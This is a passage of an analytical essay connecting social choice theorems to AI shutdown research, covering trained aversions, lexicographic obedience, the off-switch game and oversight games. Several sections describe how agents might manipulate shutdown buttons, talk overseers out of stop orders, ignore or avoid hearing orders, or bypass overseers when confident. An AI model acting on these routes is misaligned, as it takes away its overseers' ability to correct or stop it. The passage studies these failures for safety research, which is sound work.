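The cycle would disappear if each man cared only about his own reading, but a liberal society can't count on its members to have no preferences about each other's choices. *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?* finds a similar conflict in the philosopher Philip Pettit's republican account of freedom, and argues that restricting people's preferences is not an easy solution there either. According to Mapping Ignorance, the philosopher Hun Chung has proved that individual rights can still conflict with the Pareto condition when people are allowed to describe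 the same events in their own terms.

### Rights outside the ranking

The philosopher Robert Nozick replied in 1974 that Sen was wrong to let rights determine how society ranks outcomes. On his view, Prude's right not to read the book removes some options, and society ranks only those that remain.

Peter Gärdenfors, Robert Sugden, and later Wulf Gaertner, Prasanta Pattanaik and Kotaro Suzumura developed this idea using game forms. A game form lists the actions open to each person and the outcome of every combination of actions, but not anyone's preferences. Having a right means being free to choose among certain actions.

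Gaertner and his co-authors used an example about shirts to show how this differs from Sen's condition. Suppose Ruth and Sam each choose a white or a blue shirt without knowing what the other will wear. Ruth would most like them both to wear white, and would least like to wear white while Sam wears blue, so she plays safe and wears blue. Sam, who wants to look different from her, wears white. Ruth now wishes she had worn white, which would have changed only the colour of her own shirt. Under Sen's condition, the group should have ranked that outcome higher, so the result violates Ruth's liberty even though nobody interfered with her choice.

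Game forms remove the contradiction, since nothing requires the rights to fit into a ranking. They don't remove the loss. Suppose Prude and Lewd each have a copy of the book, and rank the four outcomes like this:

| | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Neither reads | Only Prude reads | Only Lewd reads | Both read |
| Lewd | Both read | Only Prude reads | Only Lewd reads | Neither reads |

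Prude prefers not to read the book and Lewd prefers to read it, whatever the other does. So only Lewd reads it, though both would have preferred that only Prude read it.

Prude and Lewd could sign a contract in which Prude agrees to read and Lewd agrees not to. Sen later objected that Prude would have a reason to cheat by pretending to read, and that a society that checked on him would hardly be liberal. For the version with one book, Gibbard had suggested in 1974 that Prude would waive his right, because insisting on it would let Lewd have the book. Prude would then read it himself, which is the result that had troubled Sen.

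### An aversion with a price

An overseer's right to stop an agent can likewise be put in the agent's preference ranking or imposed as a limit on what the agent may do. The simplest way to put it in the ranking is to train the agent to dislike manipulating its shutdown button. The agent is then no longer indifferent between two trajectories that differ only in whether it chose Prevent or Leave. This violates Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation, so the First Theorem's proof fails at its first step. It also violates Pareto Indifference, which the Third Theorem needs, if the agent dislikes manipulation even when it leaves the results at every step unchanged.

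Blocking the proof doesn't guarantee good behaviour, because a large enough gain outweighs any aversion of limited size. Suppose an agent dislikes manipulation as much as losing 500 facts, and manipulation would raise its chance of carrying on by 80 percentage points. It will leave the button alone as long as carrying on is worth less than 625 facts. If no training task offers more than 100, it will leave the button alone throughout training. If it then finds a project worth 10,000, it will manipulate, because the average gain of 8,000 facts outweighs its 500-fact aversion.

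Its overseers would have had no warning. They know it passed up gains of 80 facts, so its aversion must outweigh at least that many, but they can't tell whether the limit is 80, 500 or a million. Thornley raises this doubt about whether a trained aversion would be strong enough.

Thornley's other doubt is whether the aversion would be general enough. If training never covered some method of manipulation, the agent may have no aversion to it, however strongly it dislikes the others. Even where the aversion applies, acting against it may be one of the sacrifices that a patient agent accepts under the Third Theorem. Thornley concludes that training of this kind "can be at most part of the solution".

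Thorstad's respectful agent is averse to resisting once somebody has asked it to shut down, but he allows that it may be indifferent between manipulating and not manipulating when nobody has asked. The First Theorem can still apply in that case, so the agent might try to keep people from asking. It would not do this if it also cared what people would ask for given the chance, but developers would have to train in that concern too.

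### Obedience above any amount of work

Benavoli and colleagues argue that no finite reward for obedience is large enough. In their model, a person tells the agent either to stop or to stay on, and the agent gets a bonus *b* for doing as it was told, on top of whatever its tasks are worth. For a single task, *b* only has to exceed the most the agent could gain by disobeying. With *k* tasks, the agent compares

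$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} v(x_i) \quad\text{with}\quad \sum_{i=1}^{k} v(x_i)+b,$$

where *v*(*x*ᵢ) is the value of what it does on task *i*, and the two sums may cover different work. Suppose each task is worth 30, stopping means doing none of them, and the bonus is 100. An agent with three tasks left gives up 90 by stopping, so it stops. With four left it would give up 120, so it carries on. Whatever the bonus, a long enough list of tasks outweighs it.

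An infinite bonus fails for a different reason. An obedient agent might score ∞ + 10 for doing a job badly and ∞ + 20 for doing it well, but both equal ∞, so the agent would obey but have no reason to do good work. Benavoli and colleagues see this dilemma as the reason it is hard to build agents that are both shutdownable and useful.

Their answer is a lexicographic utility, which works like alphabetical order. Each option gets two scores, one for obedience and one for the task. The agent compares options by obedience first and uses the task score only to break ties. Such preferences are called non-Archimedean, because no number of small gains in the task can outweigh a loss in obedience.

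They would build the first number into the agent and let it learn only the second. If it learned both from people's choices, and the data left out what the person had ordered each time, the agent would learn to favour stopping or staying on, whichever people had chosen more often, regardless of its orders. Even if the data included the orders, an agent trained on too few examples could obey in some situations and not in others.

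An agent can have lexicographic preferences and still meet all six conditions of the First Theorem, for instance if its top priority is to stay switched on, so the infinite gap alone is not enough to avoid the theorem. An agent whose top priority concerns obedience violates Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation, because it ranks a trajectory in which it defies an order below an otherwise identical one. The infinite gap then answers Thornley's doubt about strength.

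Strict priority for obedience leaves a loophole, because the model assumes the agent can't influence whether a person orders it to stop. Suppose the agent's score, with obedience first and task performance second, is (1, 10) if nobody tells it to stop and (1, 2) if somebody does and it complies. Both outcomes score the same on obedience, so the agent prefers the one with the higher task score and would rather not receive the order. If it can talk its overseers out of giving the order, the First Theorem applies again and it chooses Prevent, even though it would obey any order they did give.

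### Five objectives in order

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) covers more of the ways around impossibility theorems. It begins with an impossibility result for agents that maximise a single stream of reward. In the environments this result covers, the agent receives zero reward after it shuts down. It can also tamper with its reward, fixing it permanently at more than twice the highest legitimate level. The reward function also wrongly gives some catastrophic states a positive score.

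No single reward function can satisfy all of Soares and colleagues' requirements across these environments. An agent won't shut down if it expects more than zero reward from continuing, and it will tamper with its reward if it can. It will also accept a catastrophe if that is the only way to reach something very valuable. Much of this follows from the set-up, which gives the agent nothing for obeying and a very large reward for tampering.

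Nayebi's alternative has five objectives, in order of importance:

1. Deference: wait for a person's approval instead of acting alone or switching off unasked.
2. Switch access: don't change the chance that the off switch will work.
3. Truthfulness: say only true things.
4. Caution: have as little effect as possible on a range of other goals, compared with doing nothing.
5. The task itself, with a reward that always lies between −*B* and *B*.

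The agent maximises a weighted sum of these, with weights α₁ to α₅. Choosing to wait instead of acting alone raises the deference score from −1 to 1, a gain of 2α₁. At worst, it costs the agent 2α₃ in truthfulness, α₄ in caution and 2*B*α₅ in the task. Waiting is therefore always better if

$$2\alpha_1 > 2\alpha_3+\alpha_4+2B\alpha_5.$$

Similar conditions rank truthfulness above caution, and caution above the task. Finite weights are enough here because Nayebi caps the task reward, whereas Benavoli and colleagues let the value of tasks add up without limit.

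Nayebi's agent avoids the impossibility result because rewarding deference, capping the task and fixing the objectives in advance mean that it gains nothing by tampering. Having five objectives would not be enough, since their weighted sum is still a single number. The agent breaks the same condition of the First Theorem as one with a trained aversion, because disabling the switch makes a trajectory worse even if everything else stays the same.

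This makes the agent less independent. In Nayebi's one-round game, its best policy is to wait for approval whenever it can, so an agent that takes thousands of small steps a day would need thousands of approvals. The agent still has some choice in how it asks. Among true messages with the least impact, it sends the one with the best expected result for its task, which may be the one most likely to win approval. Nayebi relies on the caution objective to rule out true statements that mislead people into irreversible outcomes, but this doesn't rule out misleading statements whose outcomes people can reverse.

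The guarantee weakens over many rounds. A choice made now can affect every later reward, and in the worst case these effects come to

$$\frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,(\alpha_1+\alpha_2+\alpha_3+\alpha_4+B\alpha_5),$$

where γ is again the agent's discount factor. Raising α₁ by 1 adds 2 to the immediate gain from waiting, but it also adds 2γ/(1 − γ) to the worst case. Once γ reaches one half, the worst case grows at least as fast as the gain, so a larger weight on deference can't restore the guarantee. An agent with γ below one half is the kind that would never spend a step on building a tool to double its output for good.

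Nayebi's theorem also requires the immediate gain from caution to exceed this worst case. That gain is at most α₄, and the first four weights sum to at least 4α₄, so γ would have to be below one ninth. He suggests clipping rewards to tighten the bound for more patient agents.

The agent will also learn its objectives imperfectly. Nayebi's bound on the chance of a failure multiplies the error by 1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² and so on, with one term for each round. With γ at 0.1 and ten rounds, that factor is about 1.1 billion. In the version published in February 2026, Nayebi says the results "do not constitute a turn-key solution" for today's language models.

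### What the overseer has to do

The safety of an agent that waits for approval depends on what its overseer approves. Nayebi describes an overseer who approves everything, including a task worth −2 when stopping would have been worth −1, so an agent that defers perfectly still does harm.

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, therefore define safety for the agent and its overseer together. Their example is a chatbot trained to keep people talking. It could steer the conversation so that the user never asks it to stop, or open a new chat window when the user does. They call an agent shutdown instructable if it meets three conditions:

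- Obedience: if the person asks for a shutdown, the agent and anything it has built shut down with certainty. This has to hold even in situations where the person would not in fact ask.
- Vigilance: the agent's conduct leaves the person able and willing to ask for a shutdown whenever, given what they know, they would expect stopping to be better for them than continuing.
- Caution: on average, shutting the agent down never leaves the person below some acceptable level, which Carey and Everitt set at zero.

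The last condition is there because an agent could make itself indispensable. If it took over a hospital's records and deleted the backups, a vigilant overseer might never want to turn the agent off.

Together, the conditions guarantee that the person gets at least zero on average. A vigilant person asks the agent to stop whenever continuing looks worse than stopping, and an obedient agent does. In every other case, continuing is at least as good as stopping. The person therefore does at least as well overall as if the agent had always stopped, and the caution condition ensures that always stopping is worth at least zero.

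Carey and Everitt also prove that obedience and vigilance protect people who change their minds. A user who came to dislike the chatbot but remained vigilant would still do at least as well as if it had shut down. An agent that ignores orders but correctly guesses what people want gives no such protection to someone who simply wants it to obey.

Other manipulation remains possible. An agent could cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power, and a vigilant overseer would let it continue because the benefit of the cure would far outweigh the harm of the manipulation.

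To produce such an agent, Carey and Everitt propose searching only the policies that meet all three conditions for the one with the highest reward. This applies Nozick's idea to an agent. A manipulative policy may still have the highest reward overall, but the search excludes it if it breaks the conditions.

That gets round the First Theorem by dropping an assumption in Thornley's framework, that an agent never takes an action when it prefers another available one. All six conditions can still hold for the agent's ranking of outcomes. But if we infer the agent's preferences from what it does, it seems to prefer Leave to Prevent even when their results match, which breaks Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation.

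Carey and Everitt acknowledge that vigilance and caution are hard to check exactly, because both depend on what is good for the person, and so checking them requires the person's true utility function. A designer who had that function could tell the agent to maximise it and would have much less need for a shutdown button. Carey and Everitt suggest approximations, such as having AI advisers debate a plan in front of the overseer, or training agents to prefer small and reversible effects. Obedience doesn't depend on anyone's values, but it requires a definition of shutdown. Cutting the power may be dangerous if the agent runs an electricity network, and useless if it has handed its work to other agents.

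### A one-in-a-billion chance

Strict priority has a cost that appears as soon as obedience is uncertain. Suppose an agent repairs water pipes, and working underground carries a one-in-a-billion chance that it will miss an order to stop. It scores its options lexicographically:

| Option | Chance of obeying an order to stop | Expected value of the work |
|---|---|---|
| Repair the pipe | 99.9999999% | 1,000,000 |
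| Stay idle above ground | 100% | 0 |

The agent stays idle, because it considers the value of the work only if the first numbers are exactly equal. It would stay idle even if the repair were worth a trillion. If disobedience instead carried a finite penalty of a billion, the risk would subtract only 1 from the value of the repair, and the agent would go underground.

The agent may not even stay idle. It would test its radio once more if doing so cut the risk from two in a trillion to one in a trillion. Real actions rarely carry exactly equal risks, so the agent might never consider its work.

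Benavoli and colleagues recognise this problem for rules such as "do not kill". Driving always carries some chance of a fatal accident, so an agent that gave this rule strict priority might refuse to drive to get coffee. They argue that an order to shut down is easier to handle because it is clear and engineers can plan for its consequences. For example, an autopilot can hand over to a qualified pilot, and other systems can switch to a safe state.

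These precautions make stopping safer but don't reduce the chance of a missed order to zero. The model of Benavoli and colleagues avoids this problem because the agent chooses whether to shut down, so obedience is certain and ties are common.

Nayebi's top objective helps because it scores whether the agent chooses to wait, which the agent can be sure of, rather than whether the person's order gets through. But the problem returns in the lower-priority objectives. The weight on caution has to be more than 2*B*/*c* times the weight on the task, where *c* is the smallest penalty the agent can incur for its impact. If *c* is a billionth, that ratio has to exceed two billion times *B*, and the agent will give up its whole task to avoid a billionth of a unit of impact. Nayebi suggests either rounding every impact up to a fixed minimum or ignoring impacts below a threshold. Rounding up keeps the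 weights manageable, but a trivial impact would still override the task. With a threshold, the agent can continue its task when the impact is trivial.

Carey and Everitt's constraints are stricter still. They require obedience with certainty, so even a one-in-a-billion chance of failure rules a policy out. If every policy has some chance of failure, none satisfies the constraints. Carey and Everitt leave the question of how close to certainty is enough for later work.

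The idle repair agent resembles Prude and Lewd with their two copies. The owner would gladly accept a one-in-a-billion risk to get the pipe mended, and the agent would get a higher task score. Because the agent respects the owner's right, both do worse. Unlike Prude, the owner could waive the right by telling the agent which risks to take. But an agent that gets more done with each waiver has a reason to seek waivers, and to describe the risks in whatever way is most likely to get the owner to agree.

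## Using more information

Arrow's social choice rules take only a ranking from each voter. A ranking records that Mara prefers the mountains to the lake, but not that her preference is weak.

In *The Possibility of Social Choice*, Sen (1999) traces this restriction to an argument from the 1930s. Until then, economists who followed Jeremy Bentham had judged policies by adding up everyone's utility. Lionel Robbins objected that nobody can compare one person's satisfaction with another's, because "every mind is inscrutable to every other mind". Most economists came to agree, and tried to judge policies from individual rankings alone. Sen points out that this left them with about as much information as a set of ballots. They could still call a change an improvement if it made everyone better off, but not if it helped some people and hurt others, as most policies do.

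### Putting numbers on the majority cycle

In 1970 Sen proposed giving the rule a utility function for each person instead of a ranking. Suppose the three voters in Condorcet's cycle get these utilities from the three options:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 10 | 5 | 4 |
| Voter 2 | 1 | 6 | 5 |
| Voter 3 | 5 | 2 | 6 |
| Total | 16 | 13 | 15 |
| Lowest | 1 | 2 | 4 |

The utilitarian sum ranks A first. A rule that gives priority to the worst off ranks C first, because C leaves nobody below 4. If two options tie on the lowest utility, this rule compares the second-lowest, and so on. Neither rule can produce a cycle, since each compares options by their utilities. Both meet Arrow's other conditions, once we restate independence so that the group's ranking of two options depends only on the utilities people get from those two.

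However, the numbers must also be comparable between people. If we multiply voter 2's utilities by ten, B wins with a total of 67, though voter 2 would still make the same choices, even between lotteries. Sen proved that Arrow's impossibility returns if a rule has to give the same result however we stretch or shift each person's scale separately.

Maximizing the sum depends on comparing people's gains and losses, while giving priority to the worst off depends on comparing how well off they are. Adding 100 to each of voter 2's utilities raises all three totals equally, so A still has the highest. But voter 2 is now never the worst off, so the option with the best minimum changes from C to A. If we instead replace every number in the original table with its square root, C still has the best minimum, but the option with the highest total changes from A to C.

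In 1977 Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers proved that these comparisons nearly determine the rule. They considered rules that meet Arrow's conditions, treat everyone alike, and favour any option that is better for someone and worse for nobody. If such a rule uses comparisons of people's gains and losses but not of their levels of welfare, it must rank options by total welfare, as utilitarianism does. If it uses comparisons of levels but not of gains and losses, and ignores people who are indifferent, it must give strict priority either to the worst off or to the best off. A mild fairness requirement then rules out priority for the best off.

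### Who does the measuring

Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, call richer information the most promising way past Arrow's theorem. This approach requires somebody to measure people's utilities and put them on a common scale. D'Aspremont and Gevers (2002), in *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability*, acknowledge that thoughtful observers can disagree completely about how to do this. One observer might use the numbers in the table and another their square roots, because the second thinks that an extra unit matters less to someone who already has a lot. They would recommend different options using the same rule, and the theory can't settle which is right.

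Rough comparisons can still be useful. Suppose an observer knows only that a unit of utility counts for between half and twice as much for voter 2 as for the others. C then has a higher total than B at every weight in that range, so the observer can reject B but still can't rank A and C.

Asking people for the numbers brings back the incentive to lie. Voter 2 can get B chosen by reporting utilities ten times too high, and Gibbard and Satterthwaite's theorem applies to numerical ballots as well as rankings. D'Aspremont and Gevers distinguish between elections, which must accept people's preferences as they are and can't prevent manipulation, and the judgments of an ethical observer, who can decide what information to use. Sen's escape is therefore better suited to a ministry comparing tax plans with data on income and health than to an election.

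### Claims that someone can check

Mechanism designers also gain from information that doesn't depend on people's honesty. If the buyer and the seller in Myerson and Satterthwaite's market could both prove their valuations, they could trade at the midpoint between them whenever the buyer valued the object more. This would be efficient, and neither would lose by trading or need a subsidy.

Evidence usually rules out only some lies. In 1986 Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont studied mechanisms in which each person can make some false claims but not others. They found that the best mechanism may then rely on people lying. Suppose a chess club wants to admit intermediate players and experts, but not novices, and players can pass as one level better than they are, but not two. The club can do this by admitting only those who claim to be experts, because intermediates can exaggerate to get in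 and novices can't. If it also admitted those who claim to be intermediates, novices would get in.

In 2014 Elchanan Ben-Porath, Eddie Dekel and Barton Lipman asked what to do when checking a claim is possible but expensive. Suppose a museum director has one free gallery, three curators want it, and checking the value of a proposed exhibition costs 2. The director's best policy is to choose a favoured curator, say Hugo, and a threshold, say 8. If neither of the other curators claims a value above 8, the director gives Hugo the gallery without checking anything. Otherwise the director checks whoever makes the highest claim and gives them the gallery if the claim is true.

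No curator gains by lying, because the other two can win only after a check and Hugo can't affect whether either of them passes the threshold. But the director has to pay for some checks, and the gallery sometimes goes to Hugo's exhibition, worth 3, when another would have been worth 7.

### The off-switch game

An AI agent may also lack information about what its overseer wants, and an order to shut down can provide some. Thorstad relies on this when he treats a shutdown request as evidence of danger. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) had already modelled this idea. Its agent tries to maximise a person's utility without knowing exactly what that utility is. The agent can switch itself off, carry out an action without giving the person a chance to intervene, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the agent off.

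Suppose a robot gardener is thinking of felling an old pear tree. It believes there is a 90 per cent chance that its owner, Irma, would welcome the extra light, making felling the tree worth 10 to her, and a 10 per cent chance that she loves the tree, making felling it worth −20.

| | Irma wants the light (90%) | Irma loves the tree (10%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fell the tree | 10 | −20 | 7 |
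| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Propose it and wait | 10 | 0 | 9 |

If Irma always judges correctly, the gardener does best to wait. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that an agent never loses by deferring to a perfectly rational person, and that it gains whenever it thinks the action might be good and might be bad. If *U* is the action's value to the person, the gain over the agent's next best choice is

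$$\Delta=\min\{\Pr(U>0)\,E[U\mid U>0],\;\Pr(U<0)\,E[-U\mid U<0]\}.$$

For the pear tree this is 2, the smaller of 9 and 2, so the gardener would give up anything less than 2 to keep Irma in charge. An agent with utility indifference would give up nothing.

The gain depends on the switch being tied to Irma's wishes. If lightning had a 10 per cent chance of switching off the gardener while it waited, regardless of what Irma wanted, waiting would be worth 0.9 × 7 = 6.3, and the gardener would do better to act at once.

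This connection also lets the game avoid the result of Thornley's First Theorem. The gardener can meet all six of the theorem's conditions and still leave its switch alone. The theorem assumes that when the button isn't pressed, an agent faces the same lottery whether it chose Prevent, Leave or Cause. Here, if the gardener leaves its switch alone and Irma doesn't press it, felling the tree is certain to be worth 10, whereas if it disables the switch, it faces a gamble worth 7.

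### Judges who make mistakes

Now suppose Irma judges wrongly with probability *e*, whichever way her real interests lie. The gardener's average from waiting becomes

$$0.9\times 10(1-e)-0.1\times 20e=9-11e.$$

This is more than 7 only if *e* is below 2/11, or about 18 per cent. If Irma makes mistakes more often than that, a gardener that cares only about her interests will bypass her.

The limit falls as the gardener becomes more confident. If felling the tree is good with probability *p*, and acting is better than switching off, the gardener waits only if

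$$e<\frac{20(1-p)}{20(1-p)+10p}.$$

| Chance that felling is good | Value of acting | Value of waiting for a perfect judge | Highest error rate the gardener accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 | 7 | 46% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 99.9% | 9.97 | 9.99 | 0.2% |

Waiting helps only when it prevents a mistake by the gardener. As the gardener becomes more certain, it expects to make fewer mistakes, but Irma is still as likely to stop it from doing something good. A completely certain agent defers only to a person it believes never errs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool. The car knows what it should do, and it would be irresponsible to show the toddler an off switch.

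Learning can therefore reduce the incentive to defer. Each time Irma approves a similar proposal, the gardener has less to gain from asking again. At 99 per cent confidence, even a perfect answer is worth only 0.2, so a short delay could be enough to stop the gardener asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also assume that the person's decision is the agent's only source of information. They note that an agent with another source might disable its switch, consult that source, and then decide for itself.

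People tend to make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this too. In their version, the person allows an action worth *U* with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-U/\beta}},$$

where *e* is now the base of natural logarithms and a larger β means a less reliable person. With β at 5, Irma wrongly stops the gardener 12 per cent of the time but wrongly lets it fell a tree she loves only 2 per cent of the time. Waiting is worth about 7.9, so the gardener waits. With β at 10, those error rates rise to 27 and 12 per cent, waiting is worth about 6.3, and the gardener fells the tree without asking.

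Keeping the agent permanently unsure makes it less useful. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, agents produced the most value when their uncertainty matched the evidence they had. Extra uncertainty made them more willing to wait but worse at choosing what to propose, and the loss grew with the number of possible actions. A gardener that ignores everything it has learned about Irma might propose felling the pear tree when she would prefer a new hedge.

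Later work has relaxed some of the model's assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) works out the agent's best choice for any beliefs and any pattern of human error. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) lets the agent learn a person's utilities from the preferences she communicates, and finds that if her rationality is limited, an agent that doesn't represent its own uncertainty will disable its switch. Gaps in her preferences can have the same effect as limited rationality. Benavoli and colleagues point out that a person forced to choose between options she can't compare may choose differently on different days, so the agent will take her for an unreliable judge.

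### Hearing an order without obeying it

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, shows that even a small error rate can stop an AI from deferring to a human. Rob, an AI assistant, is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average, and asking a perfectly reliable Alice is worth 40.5. If more than about 1.2 per cent of her answers are misleading, Rob does better to book without asking. An answer could be misleading because Rob mishears her, or because she lies or deceives herself about what she wants. Neth adds that a similar example exists for any error rate above zero, provided the agent is confident enough.

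Hearing what Alice thinks would still be useful to Rob, as long as it could then ignore her. Suppose 2 per cent of her answers are misleading and she says no. Rob now estimates a 16 per cent chance that she would like the hotel, with an average gain of 45, and an 84 per cent chance that she would dislike it, with an average loss of 5. The expected value of booking is still nearly 3, so Rob books the hotel despite her answer.

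The same reasoning holds throughout the off-switch game. If an agent would otherwise act, deferring improves its expected result by

$$-\Pr(\text{no})\,E[U\mid\text{no}].$$

This is positive only if the agent would expect the action to do more harm than good after hearing "no". The agent therefore submits to an order only when it expects to agree with it. But overseers need an off switch most when an agent is wrong and their objection would not change its mind.

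Neth argues that this defeats one purpose of the game. The agent was supposed to defer even though nobody could specify exactly what people want. If it can discount their orders, its deference depends on its initial beliefs about what they want, which are presumably just as hard to specify. An agent with strange beliefs might be confident that people would welcome a plan that stopped climate change but permanently turned the sky orange, and carry it out without asking.

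Some agents might not want to hear the order. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never lowers the expected utility of an agent that maximises expected utility and is certain to update its beliefs in the standard way. Neth doubts that AI agents will meet these conditions, because exact updating is computationally intractable and a sensible agent would allow for errors in its own reasoning.

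Designers may also want agents to be more cautious than expected utility requires, but caution can lead an agent to prefer not to have information. Suppose an agent runs a pump. Keeping it running is worth 0 for certain. Stopping it is worth 10 if the pump has a fault, which the agent thinks is 20 per cent likely, and −20 if it doesn't. The operator knows whether there is a fault and gives the right instruction 95 per cent of the time. Listening to the operator is worth 0.19 × 10 − 0.04 × 20 = 1.1 on average, so an agent that maximises expected utility listens.

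A cautious agent might instead start from the value of the worst outcome and add each improvement multiplied by the square of the chance of doing at least that well. Listening is then worth −20 + 0.96² × 20 + 0.19² × 10, or about −1.2. The agent would rather not hear from the operator. If it heard an order to stop, it would think a fault 83 per cent likely and would choose to stop, so it can avoid the risk of a mistaken order only by not listening.

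### Errors the agent doesn't allow for

An agent can be uncertain about what a person wants and still leave out an important possibility, such as an error in its own programming. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, describes an agent choosing between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth either 2 or −50, depending on what the person wants. The agent knows only that the two values are equally likely. There is also a 10 per cent chance that a programming error has reversed a sign, so that the agent counts the −50 as 54.

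The faulty agent believes the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so nothing the person says can make it choose the safe action or shut down. There is a 5 per cent chance that the agent is faulty and the risky action is disastrous. This reduces the person's average result by 2.5, which is more than they could gain from the game even if everything else went well.

Carey then replaces the agent's choice about shutdown with code that always carries out a shutdown order. The person can tell the agent to take the safe action, and shut it down if it starts on the risky one. This policy is worth 1 with a working agent and 0 with a faulty one, or 0.9 on average. However, if the faulty agent can find a route on which nobody can give the order, it takes that route and the problem returns.

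Carey objects that a switch is meant to stop an agent when its other safeguards have failed, but an agent whose deference depends on a correct model of human values may fail to defer precisely because that model is wrong. Carey concludes that unless designers can get the whole model right, the theorems are "no substitute for a working shutdown button".

### When each knows something the other doesn't

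Even an agent with the right goal and a perfectly rational overseer may have reason to bypass its switch. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give the example of an assistant that has some code for deleting a user's files. The user knows which version of the operating system she has, and the assistant knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0. Running it is worth:

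| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user learns nothing about the code from being asked. Her best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, which gives an average payoff of 1. She and the assistant do better if it runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. She follows the same policy when asked, and the average payoff rises to 7/4.

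The assistant and the user want the same thing, so when the assistant bypasses her, it does so for her benefit. If it could tell her which code it had, it could leave every decision to her, and the average would rise to 2. Garber and colleagues prove that an agent can always defer if the person knows everything the agent knows, or if the agent can tell them everything it has observed. An agent that knows everything the person knows never needs to defer.

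Between these extremes, changes that should make the assistant defer more can make it defer less. In a variant with three operating system versions (1.0, 1.1 and 2.0) and two types of code, the assistant always asks the user if she can see only the first digit of the version number. If she can see the whole number, the assistant asks about only one type of code, so being asked tells her which type it is, and she knows enough about her system to use that information. The average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3, but she makes fewer of the decisions. Garber and colleagues also construct cases in which an agent defers less because it knows less, and cases in which letting it send one extra message makes it go from always deferring to almost never deferring.

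These results assume ideal teamwork, in which the user understands the assistant's policy and can rely on its goal. An overseer who isn't sure of the goal can't tell whether the assistant bypassed her because the code was legacy or to avoid being stopped. She may reasonably accept a lower average payoff to be asked every time.

### Learning when to ask

Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, study a longer interaction that doesn't rely on uncertainty about preferences. At each step, an existing AI system proposes an action. An added control layer chooses either to play (go ahead) or to ask, while a person simultaneously chooses either to trust the system or to oversee it. The person can change the action or shut the system down only if the control layer asks and the person oversees. Otherwise, the proposed action goes ahead.

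Their main guarantee is that if the agent gains by switching from asking to playing in some situation, the person doesn't lose. The theorem applies to potential games, in which each player's total reward is a shared quantity plus a part that the player's own choices can't affect. So when the agent gains by switching, the shared quantity must have risen by the same amount. The person gains that amount too, plus any change in their separate part, which Overman and Bayati assume doesn't fall when the agent asks less often.

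The simplest way to meet these conditions is to give both players the same reward, with a large penalty for unsafe actions and small ones for asking and overseeing. If each player's reward can differ from a common reward by up to κ at each step, the person may lose as much as 4κ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With γ at 0.99, that is 400κ, so a small difference in goals can lead to a large loss over a long task.

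Overman and Bayati tested the idea on 144 simulated tasks in which an assistant uses tools such as email or a trading account. They trained one copy of a 30-billion-parameter language model to play the agent and another to play the person. On the 30 tasks held back for testing, the agent asked 99.4 per cent of the time at risky steps and 3.9 per cent of the time at safe ones. The model playing the person chose to oversee at almost the same rates.

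This agent doesn't stop deferring as it becomes more certain, because its reward favors asking whenever an unsafe action is likely enough. But someone has to specify which actions are unsafe, and a mistake in that specification can have the same effect as the reversed sign in Carey's example. Overman and Bayati have not yet tested the system with human overseers, who would be slower and less consistent than a model trained alongside the agent. If the agent chooses to play when it should have asked, the person has no way to stop it.

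## Settling for weaker guarantees

An impossibility theorem rules out a perfect result but leaves open how close we can get. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that full efficiency is impossible for a buyer and a seller, and in the same paper they worked out the best result that remains possible.

### How much trade survives

Suppose again that each trader's valuation is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so that the average gain per meeting would be 1/6 if every worthwhile trade happened. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that if each trader does best by being honest, nobody expects to lose and no outsider contributes money, the buyer's value must exceed the seller's by at least 1/2 on average in the trades that happen. If every worthwhile trade happened, the average difference would be only 1/3. Some worthwhile trades therefore have to fail, and the total loss is smallest when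 those are the trades with the smallest gains.

If the object changes hands only when the difference is at least *t*, the average difference in completed trades is *t* + (1 − *t*)/3. This equals 1/2 when *t* is 1/4. A difference of *d* has probability density 1 − *d*, so the average gain per meeting is

$$\int_{1/4}^{1} d\,(1-d)\,\mathrm{d}d=\tfrac{9}{64},$$

or 84 per cent of the ideal 1/6.

The traders can reach this figure with a simple game. Each secretly names a price, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the midpoint. The seller does best to ask for more than the object is worth to them, and the buyer to offer less. A seller who values the object at 0.3 asks for 0.45, and a buyer who values it at 0.5 offers about 0.42, so they miss a trade worth 0.2. A buyer who values it at 0.6 offers about 0.48 and gets it. In total, 44 per cent of worthwhile trades fail, but these are the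 least valuable ones, so the traders lose only 16 per cent of the possible gains.

Requiring strategy-proofness would lower the total further. If the traders fix a price of 1/2 in advance and trade only when both agree, neither has a reason to lie, but the average gain falls to 1/8, or 75 per cent of the ideal. In 1987 Kathleen Hagerty and William Rogerson proved that fixed prices, or lotteries over them, are the only strategy-proof mechanisms that never leave a trader worse off and give the seller everything the buyer pays.

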